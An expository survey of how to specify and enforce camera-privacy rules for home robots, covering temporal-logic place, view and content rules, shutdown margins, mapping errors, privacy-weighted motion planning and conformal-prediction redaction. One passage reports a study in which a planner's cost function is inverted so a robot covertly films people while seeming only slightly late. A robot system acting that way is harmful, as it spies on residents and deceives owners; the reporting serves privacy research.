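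Planning time is unlikely to be the obstacle in a flat. Luo and Liu also tested their planner in simulated homes, on chores such as moving a box to a sofa. Planning four chores for one robot took 13 seconds on average, but these chores included no privacy rule.

The two papers differ more importantly in which robots the camera rule covers and when. Schillinger and colleagues state it once for the whole mission, so it binds every robot until the mission ends. Luo and Liu attach a copy to each of the three photograph tasks, and they define a task's formula as applying only to the robots working on that task at that moment. A robot carrying the document could therefore film the corridor without breaking any formula, though it probably wouldn't, because the planner penalizes each action and so tends to leave out unnecessary ones.

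Schillinger, Bürger and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Decomposition of Finite LTL Specifications for Efficient Multi-Agent Planning*, had already given a small example of this problem. The mission is F *a* ∧ F *b* ∧ G(*b* → *c*), which means do *a*, do *b*, and never have *b* without *c*. It splits correctly into F *a* ∧ G(*b* → *c*) and F *b* ∧ G(*b* → *c*), with the "always" part in both. If the first task is only F *a*, a robot can complete it with a run that includes *b* without *c*, which violates the mission.

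A single robot in a flat can have the same problem. If the camera rule is attached to the towel errand, it lapses when the robot starts on the laundry. Place rules should therefore be attached to the robot. Deleting the forbidden state from its map before any planning begins applies the rule to every errand.

Readers may not notice such gaps. In a user study, Luo and Liu asked people with a scientific or technical background to match formulas to descriptions of block-sorting tasks. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time for flat formulas and 86.3% for the tree form. These figures exclude five of the 25 participants, whom Luo and Liu dropped for low accuracy. The questions were about the order of tasks, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice that a camera rule's scope was too narrow.

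### Switching off before the threshold

The planner's model treats the camera as off as soon as the robot gives the command, but a real camera takes time to shut down, and the robot keeps moving. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 m/s, the camera takes 0.6 s to stop capturing, and the robot's position estimate may be off by up to 0.15 m. The robot covers 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 m during the shutdown and may be 0.15 m closer to the bathroom than it estimates. It must therefore start switching the camera off when it estimates that the camera is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 m from the threshold.

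The 0.45 m must be measured from the camera, not from the centre of the robot. If the camera sits 0.2 m in front of the centre, a robot that measures from its centre must start shutting off the camera at 0.65 m. Halving the robot's speed shortens the 0.45 m to 0.30 m. On the way out, only the position error matters, because a camera that starts late does no harm.

In LTL, an engineer can require the camera to be off one step early:

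G((*bath* ∨ X *bath*) → ¬*cam*).

The camera must be off whenever the robot is in the bathroom or will be there at the next step. The plan in the table above satisfies this rule because the robot switches the camera off in the hall at step 4 and enters the bathroom at step 5. The trace in the first section breaks the rule.

Whether one step is early enough depends on how long a step lasts, and Tumova and colleagues point out that engineers construct traces in different ways. They can start a new step whenever a basic statement becomes true or false. Switching off the camera is such a change, so the formula would accept a camera that the robot switched off a millisecond before reaching the threshold. Engineers can instead sample the robot at fixed intervals. At one sample every 0.1 s, the 0.6 s shutdown takes six steps, so the formula has to look six steps ahead.

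Signal temporal logic (STL) avoids the problem by including real time in the formula. G(F[0, 0.6] *bath* → ¬*cam*) requires the camera setting to be "off" whenever the robot will be in the bathroom at any point within the next 0.6 seconds. STL also gives a degree of satisfaction, called robustness. If the camera must stay at least 0.45 m from the threshold while it is on, a run that comes no closer than 0.52 m satisfies the rule by 0.07 m, and one that reaches 0.40 m violates it by 0.05 m. However, planning and verification are in general undecidable for STL, whereas they are generally decidable for LTL. It therefore makes sense to plan the errand in LTL and use STL for the last half metre before the threshold.

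A simpler solution is to make the robot wait outside the bathroom until the camera reports that it is off. A slow shutdown then delays the towel but can't break the rule, because the robot enters only after that report. In *Robust Multi-Robot Optimal Path Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ulusoy, Smith and colleagues (2012) studied a related question for teams of robots with uncertain travel times, and characterised a class of LTL formulas that are robust to such timing errors.

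### When the position is uncertain

Stopping at the door doesn't help a robot that has misjudged where the door is. A safer rule refers to what the robot can rule out. Let *maybebath* be true whenever at least one position compatible with the robot's estimate lies in the bathroom. The rule is then

G(*maybebath* → ¬*cam*).

With an error of 0.15 m, *maybebath* becomes true 0.15 m before the estimated threshold, and the shutdown distance is added to that. If the error grows, so does the zone in which the camera must be off, with no change to the formula.

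The rule can make the uncertainty worse, because a robot that uses its camera to locate itself loses track of its position while the camera is off. By the time it has delivered the towel, the error may have grown from 0.15 m to 0.5 m, so it must drive until it estimates that it is half a metre past the threshold before it may turn the camera back on. A narrow hall may not have that much room. After a restart, the robot may have no position estimate at all. It then can't rule out being in the bathroom, so the camera stays off and the robot needs another way to locate itself, such as a laser scanner or contact with its charger.

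A planner can account for uncertainty about the robot's position in advance. Tumova and colleagues plan paths for a robot whose sensors work better in some areas than in others. One specification requires the robot to stay in a region until its position is certain enough, and to slow down whenever the uncertainty is above a threshold. In the flat, the robot could determine its position accurately in the hall before it approaches the bathroom.

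The fixed limit of 0.15 m is also a simplification, because sensor noise usually has no hard limit. Without one, the guarantee can only be a probability. If the error exceeds 0.15 m in the wrong direction on one entry in a hundred, and the robot enters the bathroom five times a day, the camera will still be running at the threshold about once every 20 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far in the robot gets with the camera on, since a few centimetres may show the door frame and two metres may show the shower.

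### Wrong labels and hand-drawn zones

A robot can locate itself to the millimetre and still misidentify the bathroom. In the rule G(*bath* → ¬*cam*), *bath* is true wherever the robot's semantic map has the label "bathroom". If the software detects a washing machine in the bathroom and labels the room "laundry", the robot can film the resident in the shower without violating the rule.

Room labels also go out of date. After a hip operation, the resident may wash and use a commode in the bedroom, while the room's label on the map stays the same.

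The default-deny form of the office rule helps with some of these errors. If the camera may run only in rooms that the map labels as kitchen, living room or hall, a room without a label is off limits. The robot is less useful there until somebody labels the room. The rule still fails if a bathroom is labelled "kitchen". Some researchers write the uncertainty into the specification, and Tumova and colleagues cite logics that refer to the probability of the robot's location relative to landmarks in a semantic map. An engineer could then allow the camera only where the probability of being in a bathroom is below, say, 1%. A flat has so few rooms that asking the resident to confirm each label is probably more reliable, provided the robot asks again from time to time.

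Some bathrooms have no door, such as a shower area that opens onto a bedroom. In *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019) let residents draw a "virtual border". It consists of a chain of points on the floor, another point marking the side to block, and a number for how strongly to block it. A closed chain encloses an area. If the chain is open, the software extends both ends in a straight line until they meet a wall, so two points across the opening are enough to separate the shower from the bedroom.

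The software then marks the area on the map as if it were solid, and the robot drives around it. This border enforces "never enter". For the camera-off rule, the same outline would have to make *bath* true without blocking the robot. Sprute and colleagues also suggest that a lower number, such as 75%, could one day mean "avoid this area unless necessary". This would suit a carpet better than a bathroom, where the resident should decide what counts as necessary.

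Sketching a zone's border on the robot's map is inaccurate, according to Sprute and colleagues, because it is hard to match points on the map to points in the room. If the resident draws the border 0.2 m too far inside the bathroom, for example, the switching distance increases from 0.45 m to 0.65 m.

Users can mark borders in the room itself instead of on a map. In the same group's *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (2017), the user guides the robot along the border, which is accurate but takes longer for longer borders. In *Virtual Borders*, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017) had 15 non-experts draw borders on a tablet that overlays them on a live view of the room. This was as accurate as using a laser pointer or visual markers, and significantly faster.

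The 2019 system uses the laser pointer again and adds fixed cameras in the home, so the robot no longer has to follow the spot. Some camera still has to see the spot, so it films the edge of the bathroom before the rule is in place. The resident should set up the border while nobody is in the bathroom.

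## Rules about view, when the camera sees into a room from outside

Suppose the robot stands in the hall, 1.0 m in front of the open bathroom door and facing it, with its camera on at about waist height. The door is 0.8 m wide, so the doorway spans an angle of 2 × arctan(0.4 / 1.0) ≈ 43.6°. If the camera has a 42° field of view, the picture shows only the bathroom. Yet because the robot is in the hall, *bath* is false and the place rule G(*bath* → ¬*cam*) is satisfied. Even from 2 m away, the doorway fills about half the width of the picture.

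Robots on sale have the same gap. Owners of Astro, Amazon's home robot, can mark "Out of Bounds" zones on its map. Ring, Amazon's home-security brand, says on a help page that Astro can't enter these zones but its camera can still see into them.

### The view rule

To state a view rule exactly, let q be the robot's configuration, meaning its position and heading on the floor together with the angles of any joints that move the camera. The visible region V(q) contains every point that meets three conditions:

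- The point lies within the camera's range.
- The line from the lens to the point makes an angle of at most half the field of view with the direction in which the camera is aimed.
- No obstacle crosses that line.

If P is the protected region, the view rule is

G(*cam* → V(q) ∩ P = ∅).

Whenever the camera is capturing, the visible region and the protected region must have no point in common.

Software can check the third condition by ray tracing. It follows a straight line from the lens across the map until the line hits an obstacle, and treats everything beyond the obstacle as hidden. *Privacy-Aware Smart Cameras* (Qin, Esterle and Pournaras, 2026) computes the view of simulated city cameras this way.

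Depth cameras have a specified range, often a few metres, but an ordinary colour camera has no such cut-off. With a 42° field of view and 1,920 pixels across the picture, a face 0.16 m wide still covers 80 pixels at a distance of 5 m. In a small flat, the safest assumption is that the camera can see as far as the next wall.

The engineer also has to choose P. If P is the whole bathroom, the view rule implies the camera-off rule, because a camera inside the bathroom always sees at least the space in front of it. If P is only the shower and the toilet, the robot may enter with its camera on as long as it looks elsewhere. It could then use its camera to hang the towel on a rail beside the door, which the camera-off rule made impossible.

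### Planning where to look

Suppose a robot drives down the middle of a 1 m wide hall with its camera fixed straight ahead, and the bathroom door is in the left wall. The left edge of the camera's view, 21° off centre, meets that wall 0.5 / tan 21° ≈ 1.3 m ahead of the lens. As the robot approaches, it films part of the bathroom at an angle, and it stops filming the room once the whole doorway is less than 1.3 m ahead. A rule such as "camera off within a metre of the bathroom door" would switch the camera off just when it could no longer see into the bathroom.

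If the camera can turn, the robot can aim it 21° to the right, so that the left edge of the view runs parallel to the wall and never reaches the doorway. The robot can then drive the same route at the same speed without filming the bathroom. A planner that chooses only the route would miss this solution.

To find it, the planner must include the camera's direction in each state. The model for the place rule had only 10 states. A flat of 40 m² divided into squares 0.25 m wide has 640 positions. With 16 headings, 8 camera angles and 2 camera settings, that makes 163,840 states, which a computer can easily search with the same method. But a camera on a robot's wrist moves with every joint of the arm, and eight joints with ten positions each already give 100 million combinations, so planners for such robots work with a random sample of configurations instead.

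A robot that must keep its camera turned away from the bathroom may be unable to look where it is going. *Look before you sweep* (2019) studies robots that may never move through space they have not yet observed. In one example, a robot has to enter a hallway camera-first, back out, turn round and reverse in. A household robot under both requirements might have no acceptable way past an open bathroom door unless another sensor, such as a laser scanner near the floor, checks the path ahead.

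A resident can also see when a camera has turned away. *Ask Before It Tells* (2026) describes a bedside robot whose head turns to the wall while its lens retracts behind an "eyelid". The resident triggers this by showing a palm, and it ends after a set time. The design is meant to let people tell whether the robot is watching without trusting an indicator controlled by software, but nobody has yet tested whether they interpret it that way.

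### Doors, mirrors, glass and people

The calculation of V(q) is only as good as the map of obstacles, and a map made for driving is not the right one.

The camera's view into a bathroom depends on whether the door is open, so the model needs a variable for the door's position. If the position is unknown, the robot should treat the door as open. It can't safely check with its camera, because a picture of the open door would also show the inside of the bathroom.

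Mirrors let the camera see around corners. If a mirror hangs in the hall opposite the bathroom door, a robot with its back to the bathroom can film the shower. A flat mirror in a known position acts as a second camera, located at the real camera's reflection and looking out through the mirror's frame. V(q) is then everything that either camera sees.

But the robot has to know that the mirror is there, and current systems handle mirrors badly. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 1,011 pictures of scenes with mirrors and other reflective surfaces. The models often confused reflected objects with directly visible ones, even though the researchers had marked the reflective surfaces for them. Adding depth measurements gave no consistent benefit, because a depth sensor measures the light's whole path via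 the mirror. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that mirrors lowered the success rates of five control systems for robots that handle objects by between 10.8 and 56.7 percentage points on average. A robot that mistakes a reflection for a real object will also miscalculate which room it is filming, although neither test was about privacy. A flat has few mirrors, so a resident can mark them by hand.

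Glass causes the opposite error. Laser beams often pass through glass, so glass walls and doors go missing from maps and robots drive into them. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fills these gaps by combining camera images with laser data, and marks the panes as obstacles. It covered 82% of the glass in nine building-scale scenes, compared with at most 61% for earlier methods. Marking glass as an obstacle helps the robot avoid collisions, but a planner that used the same map for a view rule would conclude that a glass shower screen hides the person behind it. The robot therefore needs separate maps of what blocks its movement and what blocks its view. A sofa, for example, blocks movement but may not block the view of a camera at head height.

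The protected region P may have to move with a person. If P is the bathroom, it no longer covers a resident who steps out undressed. The engineer can instead define P as a sphere around the person, but must then allow for movement. If the sphere has a radius of 0.4 m, the person walks at 1 m/s and the camera takes 0.6 s to shut down, the radius must grow to 1.0 m. Errors in the robot's position estimate enlarge P further, as they did for place rules. The robot must also find the person without filming them first, for example with a laser scanner.

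### A price on looking

In *Robots as AI Double Agents*, Shome, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) put the camera's view into a motion planner and measured the effect. Their planner, PRM*, builds a roadmap by sampling random configurations of the robot and joining nearby ones by collision-free motions. It normally searches the roadmap for the shortest path from start to goal. Shome and colleagues had it minimize a weighted length instead, using a privacy weight w greater than 1. The length of a stretch of motion is multiplied by w if the camera's view touches a protected region and divided by w if it doesn't.

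The planner therefore weights a metre with a violation w² times as heavily as a metre without one. At w = 2 the robot will drive up to four metres to avoid one metre of filming, and at w = 10 up to a hundred.

The simulated robot was a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, whose camera had a 42° field of view and a range of 2 m. The protected regions were spheres with a 40 cm radius around people's heads. In two of the three cases, the camera was on the robot's wrist, with one person standing opposite the robot in one case and three in the other. In the third, the robot had a movable camera on its head and drove among nine people. For each weight, the experiment used 100 random pairs of start and goal, and measured the path length and the fraction of the path on which the camera's view touched a sphere.

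With no privacy weight, the robot facing three people had at least one of them in view for about a quarter of its motion, though its task didn't require it to look at them. With every positive weight tested (2, 5 and 10), violations fell below 0.25% in all three cases, and the paths stayed relatively short.

The paper's title refers to the reverse setting, in which the planner favors filming people and penalizes everything else. The robot then does its job while spying on the people around it. At the mildest such setting (w = −2 in the paper), the camera had people in view for more than 58% of the motion on average, while the paths were less than 1.4 times as long as normal. Stronger settings made the paths much longer. An owner who saw only that the robot arrived a little late would have no reason to suspect spying. Changing the cost function takes little work because open-source planning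 software already accepts custom ones.

Even the good result is not quite good enough for a bathroom. In a one-minute motion, 0.25% is 0.15 seconds, or four or five frames of video at 30 frames a second. The simulation was also easier than a real home, because the people stood still and the planner received the protected regions as input, so it did not have to detect anyone.

### Letting a vision-language model choose the route

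In *PANav* (Yu, Kasaei and Cao, 2024), a vision-language model chooses the robot's route, so nobody has to define a protected region. The robot carries sensitive things through offices, such as a classified file to the HR department. The software finds the few shortest routes through the hallways and draws each one on an overhead map of the building. GPT-4 Turbo receives these maps with the instruction and picks the most private route. It does this five times, and the robot takes the route picked most often.

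They compared these choices with the shortest route in three scanned buildings, using three errands in each.

| Building | Risk score, shortest route | Risk score, PANav | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 3 | 1,929 | 961 | 47% |
| Area 4 | 682 | 321 | 62% |
| Area 5a | 2,391 | 1,565 | 51% |

The paper's text gives 1,805 instead of 1,565 for the last building, which would make the reduction there about 25% rather than 35%.

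The risk score is a poor guide to what a camera sees. It adds up a value for each point on the route, and the paper's formula makes that value highest at the points farthest from any office or conference room, open areas that Yu and colleagues take to be the most crowded. A robot that passes close to a row of open office doors therefore gets a low risk score. This may suit a robot that has to keep a file away from onlookers, but it is nearly the opposite of a view rule. The model also plans only the route, not the camera's direction, and the researchers leave encounters with people on the route to future work.

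Later work from the same group suggests another reason for caution. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of route chooser to deliver a confidential document to either of two HR employees whose offices were equally far away. The prompt described them as "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and "Mary, 55 years old, American". Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently chose Mary. Randomising the personal details made the choices more even. Newer models may be less biased, but a route that depends on an employee's age is hard to predict, let alone guarantee.

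Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, cite PANav but address the reverse problem of what observers can see of the robot. They plan its movements so that friendly observers can guess its destination and hostile ones can't. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on large AI models, lists PANav as an example of privacy-aware planning and calls existing privacy measures fragmented.

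A vision-language model could still be useful in a flat if it chose only among routes that had already passed an exact check of the view rule. A bad choice would then delay the robot without compromising the resident's privacy.

### A price or a limit

Shome and colleagues penalize filming, whereas the view rule forbids it. We can compare the two by adding a door between the flat's bedroom and kitchen. A robot in the living room needs to reach the kitchen. Its camera is fixed and must stay on for steering, and the bathroom door is open. The route through the hall is 6 m long, and the bathroom is in view for 0.5 m. The route through the bedroom is 14 m long, and the bathroom is never in view.

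At w = 2, the total is 5.5 / 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.75 for the hall and 14 / 2 = 7 for the bedroom, so the planner chooses the hall and films the bathroom for one second (half a metre at 0.5 m/s). At w = 5, the total is 3.6 for the hall and 2.8 for the bedroom, so the planner takes the bedroom detour. The planner switches routes at w = √17 ≈ 4.1. The view rule makes the robot take the detour however long it is.

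Now suppose someone shuts the bedroom door.

| | Price, w = 2 | Price, w = 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways open | hall, films the bathroom | bedroom | bedroom |
| Bedroom door shut | hall, films the bathroom | hall, films the bathroom | no route |

No finite weight changes the second row, because the planner takes the available route with the lowest total weight, however high that total is. A resident who had watched the robot use the bedroom for weeks could easily believe it was under a ban.

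Limits on what robots may see make routes harder to find. In *Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding*, Lev Lehman, Stern and Shani (2026) planned routes for 10 to 50 robots that were forbidden to see one another. In one small maze, their planners found solutions within a minute only when each robot could see nothing beyond its own square. Routes may still have existed for robots that could see farther, since the method can miss solutions.

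Some researchers soften the limit for this reason. Qin and colleagues forbid their city cameras to cover private areas, but let the edges of the view overlap them slightly so that every camera has a permitted direction. This reduced violations by an average of 95.33% compared with a version that only discouraged such views, and reduced coverage of public areas by 3.38%. The permitted overlap is presumably one reason that some violations remained. *Advanced Algorithms for Autonomous Guidance of Solar-powered UAVs* (2024) makes only the most sensitive areas no-fly zones for a drone and penalizes flying over the others.

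The drone's division between limits and penalties would also suit a flat. A limit would keep the camera from seeing into the bathroom, and penalties would cover lesser preferences, such as keeping the camera off a messy desk. Such a limit is less restrictive at home than in a maze full of robots, because a home robot that finds no permitted route can turn its camera aside, or switch it off if it has another way to steer. If it can do neither, it can wait in the living room and ask someone to close the bathroom door.

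## Rules about image content, such as hiding people and objects

A content rule that requires a robot to remove the resident from every picture still lets it film in any room. Under this rule, a robot that would otherwise have no permitted route past an open bathroom door could drive past with its camera on.

For such a rule, each state of the trace is one frame of video. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception*, gave a robot in a private home the rule

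G(¬*laptop* ∧ ¬*medication* ∧ ¬*person*).

Here *laptop* is true if a laptop is visible in the frame, and the other two terms are defined the same way. The rule applies to the video after the robot's software has edited it. Like iRobot's promise to delete pictures of people, it therefore cannot prevent the robot from capturing the original images.

A rule that hides listed people and objects in the image gives the right result for nursing care in bed, an empty bathroom and an undressed resident in the living room. Turning the camera off whenever a person is in view does too, but the hiding rule lets the camera stay on. However, it hides only what is on the list, so incontinence pads on the bathroom shelf stay visible until somebody adds them.

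A content rule can also have conditions. For a robot that should notice people without identifying them, Choi and colleagues use G(*person* → ¬*face*). Because every face belongs to a person, this rule differs from G ¬*face* only when the software makes mistakes. In a close-up, for example, a detector may find a face but no person. The conditional rule then allows the face, so G ¬*face* is safer.

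### From a detector's score to a guarantee

The method, privacy-constrained video streaming, takes each frame through four steps.

1. Detect. An object detector takes the frame and a word such as "laptop", and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1.
2. Calibrate. Detectors tend to be overconfident, so the software converts the score into a lower bound on the probability that the detector is right.
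3. Update. The software multiplies the bound for this frame by the bound for the video so far.
4. Blur. If the result is below a threshold that the user chose, the software blurs or blacks out some of the detected objects and starts again at step 1. Otherwise it releases the frame.

Step 2 uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a detector's past errors to bound its next one. Suppose an engineer has 99 correctly labeled pictures. The error for each picture is 1 minus the score the detector gave the object actually in it, so a laptop with a score of 0.7 has an error of 0.3. If the next picture comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks when all 100 are sorted, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the first 99. If that value is 0.8, the detector will give a real object a score of at least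 0.2 in 95% of cases.

In general, with K labelled pictures and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest error (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*). This holds for any detector, provided the new picture and the labelled ones are "exchangeable", meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities.

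Choi and colleagues run this calculation in reverse, from the score to a probability. If the detector gives "person" a score of 0.1, the software looks up the share of labelled pictures with an error of at most 0.9. If that share is 97%, it takes 0.97 as a lower bound on the probability that nobody is in the frame. For scores above 0.5, it looks up the share with an error no larger than the score and takes that as a lower bound on the probability that the object is present.

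In the paper's example of step 3, the bound for the video so far is 0.8. The new frame certainly shows a person, and the probability that it shows no face is at least 0.7, so the new bound is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the user's threshold is 0.75, the software has to blur the possible face and compute the bound again. For the indoor rule, a frame complies only if all three kinds of object are absent, so the software multiplies three bounds. If each is 0.99, the frame's bound is about 0.97.

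One number summarises all earlier frames, so the software never has to recheck them, and this step takes the same time however long the video gets. Every factor is at most 1, so the bound can never rise, even if later frames are blurred or completely black. Once the bound reaches the threshold, the robot must stop streaming or start a new count.

Conformal prediction also doesn't justify the conversion in step 2. The labelled pictures show how often the detector gives a low score when a person is present. The resident needs to know how often a person is present when the score is low, which also depends on how often people are in view. Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.1 or less to 3% of frames with a person and 90% of frames without one, and that 900 of every 1,000 frames show the resident while the robot helps them dress. Of those 900 frames, 27 get a low score, as do 90 of the 100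 empty frames. The resident therefore appears in 27 / 117, or about 23%, of the low-scoring frames, but the method would assume at most 3%. An engineer can avoid this error by fixing one cut-off in advance and hiding everything that scores above it. The 3% is then a correct limit on the share of people the software misses.

### What the tests measured

The home rule comes from a demonstration in which a robot carried objects and cleaned in a private residence. The threshold was 0.80, and the guarantee for the complete operation was 0.81. The 0.81 is a lower bound on the probability that no frame broke the rule, so there could be up to a 19% chance that a person, a laptop or medication was visible at least once.

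Choi and colleagues ran their large tests on assembled videos rather than in homes. They made 125 videos of 10 to 200 frames by inserting photographs of people from ImageNet, a standard image collection, among random other pictures. The average success ratio was 0.97 and did not decline in longer videos. In another 160 videos, from the MS COCO collection, they varied the number of object types in the rule, and the average was 0.94. In 1,000 videos assembled from driving footage, where the software had to hide things such as number plates, the ratio stayed above 0.8 at every length. Even the longest of these videos would last only about 14 seconds at 14 frames a second.

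The success ratio is the fraction of private objects that the software hid. A single visible object breaks the rule, so many videos can violate it even when the ratio is high. For example, if each video contains 20 private objects and the software hides each one with an independent probability of 0.97, it hides all of them in only 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% of videos. The paper cites the high per-object ratios as evidence that its theoretical bounds hold, but those bounds apply to whole videos.

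The method outperformed a conventional redaction program tuned to miss few objects. On 25-frame videos, the method's average score was 0.993 and its lowest was 0.9, compared with 0.943 and 0.5 for the program.

Performance changed when Choi and colleagues substituted other detectors, and most failures in the driving footage involved motorcycle plates, which the detector recognised poorly. A detector in a home could also recognise "medication" poorly, because the category covers bottles, blister packs, inhalers and loose tablets in a dish.

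The detector also takes most of the computing time. Detecting one object type takes 69 milliseconds per frame on a graphics processor, which allows about 14 frames a second. The indoor rule has three types, so it takes about 207 milliseconds and allows fewer than five. On an ordinary processor, at 159 milliseconds per type, the rule would allow two. Repeated blurring adds to this. In a test with 10-frame videos, the software went through 31 to 34 rounds on average and took about 0.3 seconds per frame. A robot driving at 0.5 m/s covers 15 cm in that time.

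Hiding parts of an image can also make the robot worse at its job. An outdoor robot still stopped for pedestrians after the software had hidden their faces, because the rest of their bodies remained visible. The indoor rule hides the whole person. Choi and colleagues define a leak as a deep-learning model being able to detect a private object in the released video, so if the rule holds, the robot cannot find the resident in that video either. To avoid driving into the resident, it needs another sensor or the original frames. The definition also leaves out human viewers, and a daughter may well recognise her mother from a blurred figure in a familiar armchair.

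### How fast the guarantee decays

A home robot films for much longer than 14 seconds. The table shows the bound for the whole video at 14 frames a second, assuming every frame has the same bound.

| Running time | 0.999 per frame | 0.9999 per frame | 0.99999 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (140 frames) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1 minute (840 frames) | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 10 minutes (8,400 frames) | 0.0002 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
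| 1 hour (50,400 frames) | practically 0 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

For the bound to stay at 0.8 for an hour, the per-frame failure probability δ must satisfy (1 − δ)^50,400 = 0.8. This gives δ ≈ 0.0000044, or about four errors per million frames.

Conformal prediction needs about 226,000 labelled pictures to certify such a low rate, because Lindemann and colleagues show that it gives a usable bound only if K ≥ (1 − δ) / δ. Someone has to look at these pictures to label them, and if they come from real homes, this is the same kind of work that led to the Roomba leak.

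Multiplication may be too pessimistic, because real errors cluster. A detector that misses a pill bottle from one angle will probably miss it in the next frame too. If one frame in 1,000 is wrong, and the wrong frames come in runs of 84 (six seconds), a run occurs about once every 100 minutes. About 99% of minutes then contain no violation, compared with 43% in the table. The total exposure is the same, but six continuous seconds is long enough to read the bottle's label.

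However, clustering doesn't make the multiplied figure a guaranteed minimum. The proof requires each frame's bound to hold given that all earlier frames complied, but calibration on separate pictures gives only an average over frames. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the highest guarantee possible for a minute of 840 frames at 0.999 per frame is 1 − 840 × 0.001 = 0.16.

### Whether the calibration holds in a new home

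A new home can easily violate exchangeability. Medicine may come in unfamiliar boxes, the lighting may be dim, and a robot vacuum's camera films people from ankle height, while most photographs show them from eye level. The robot would still display its original guarantee, but *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that such violations are common and that the true coverage can then fall below the stated level.

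The average miss rate can also hide a high miss rate for one type of object. Choi and colleagues calibrate all object types together so that users can add new ones. Suppose medication makes up 5% of the labelled pictures, and the detector misses 40% of it but only 1% of everything else. The overall miss rate is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 3%. A resident who cares mainly about medication might be reassured by that figure, even though the robot would fail to hide four in ten of their pill bottles. Calibrating each type separately would reveal this, but it needs enough labelled pictures of each.

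In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrate on whole rooms, so they don't have to multiply probabilities across frames. Their four-legged robot has to walk around chairs, which its detector encloses in boxes. For each of several hundred rooms, they calculate how much the software must enlarge the boxes to cover every chair from every viewpoint in a fixed sample. Conformal prediction then gives an enlargement that, with a chosen probability, will be enough for an entire visit to a new room.

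They set that probability at 85%, calibrated in simulation and tested the robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs. It completed 90% of the trials safely. When they instead calibrated on errors averaged over viewpoints, the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and collided in half of them. The averaged method enlarged the boxes by 0.02 m, while the method based on the worst viewpoint enlarged them by 0.73 m.

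A content rule could use the same idea. The software would enlarge the blurred area around each person until it covered them in every frame from the calibration homes. But the worst frame would determine the size of the blur everywhere, and enlarging boxes does little to hide an object that the detector misses. The chairs also stood still, whereas residents move. And a guarantee of 85% is an average over homes, so the rule may fail in about one home in seven, and residents cannot know in advance whether theirs is one of them.

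### Lower resolution at closer range

If the software can't find every private object, the robot can instead lower the resolution of the whole image. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 62 people about how low it should be. Of these, 66% would not let a robot scan everything in their private spaces clearly. Most preferred a camera that captures little detail to one that takes a sharp picture and blurs it afterwards. For a face or an identity card, they generally found 32 × 32 pixels or fewer acceptable, and tended to prefer 16 × 16 or fewer.

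A further 149 people judged still pictures from drives in which a robot passed a face, a passport, a credit card or a private chat on its way to a piece of furniture or another target. They saw each scene at four resolutions, from 384 × 384 down to 8 × 8, and at three distances. They judged at what resolution the picture no longer contained private information, and at what resolution the information was there but no longer recognisable. The table gives the most common answers.

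| Distance | No private information in the picture | Private information not recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| more than 3 m | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 |
| 0.9 to 1.2 m | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 m | 16 × 16 or 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |

Huang and colleagues therefore propose a "distance-to-resolution" policy, in which the robot lowers its image resolution as it approaches something private and the user decides how early this happens. The stricter column would suit a user who wants no private information in the picture.

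The geometry makes these answers plausible. With a 42° field of view, a face 0.16 m wide spans about two pixels at 3 m in a 32 × 32 picture. At 1 m it would span nearly seven, or about three in a 16 × 16 picture. At 0.4 m it would span about four in an 8 × 8 picture. An engineer could therefore replace the table with a single limit on the number of pixels across a face.

The policy for a strict user can also be written as the formula G((*cam* ∧ *near*) → *coarse*), where *near* means that something private may be within 1.2 m and *coarse* means that the picture has at most 16 × 16 pixels. The robot should not need a sharp picture to tell whether *near* is true. It could measure the distance to the nearest surface with a laser scanner and treat any surface as private, though its view would then be coarse throughout a narrow hall.

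The participants were on average about 27 years old and looked at pictures on a screen, so the results may not apply to an 80-year-old with a robot beside the bed. None of the pictures showed anyone undressed. Someone who accepts images in which their face is three pixels wide may not accept a coarse image of themselves in the shower, especially if they live alone and any viewer would know who it was.

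### Blurring after capture, or capturing less

Software can blur the resident and leave the rest of the image sharp, so the robot can still read a washing machine's dial. But the software must detect the resident first, and *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025) points out that missing even one person is a complete privacy leak. It adds that advanced reconstruction methods can often recover an image from its blurred version. Blacking out the area prevents this reconstruction, but the software can still miss someone.

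A camera that captures only 16 × 16 pixels removes the need to detect what to hide and leaves no sharp original to leak, but the robot sees much less. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a robot using images this small had to find a sofa, a chair, a table or a painting. It succeeded in 85% of 40 trials, compared with 92.5% at full resolution. The low resolution is good enough for finding a sofa, but hanging a towel on a rail probably needs more detail.

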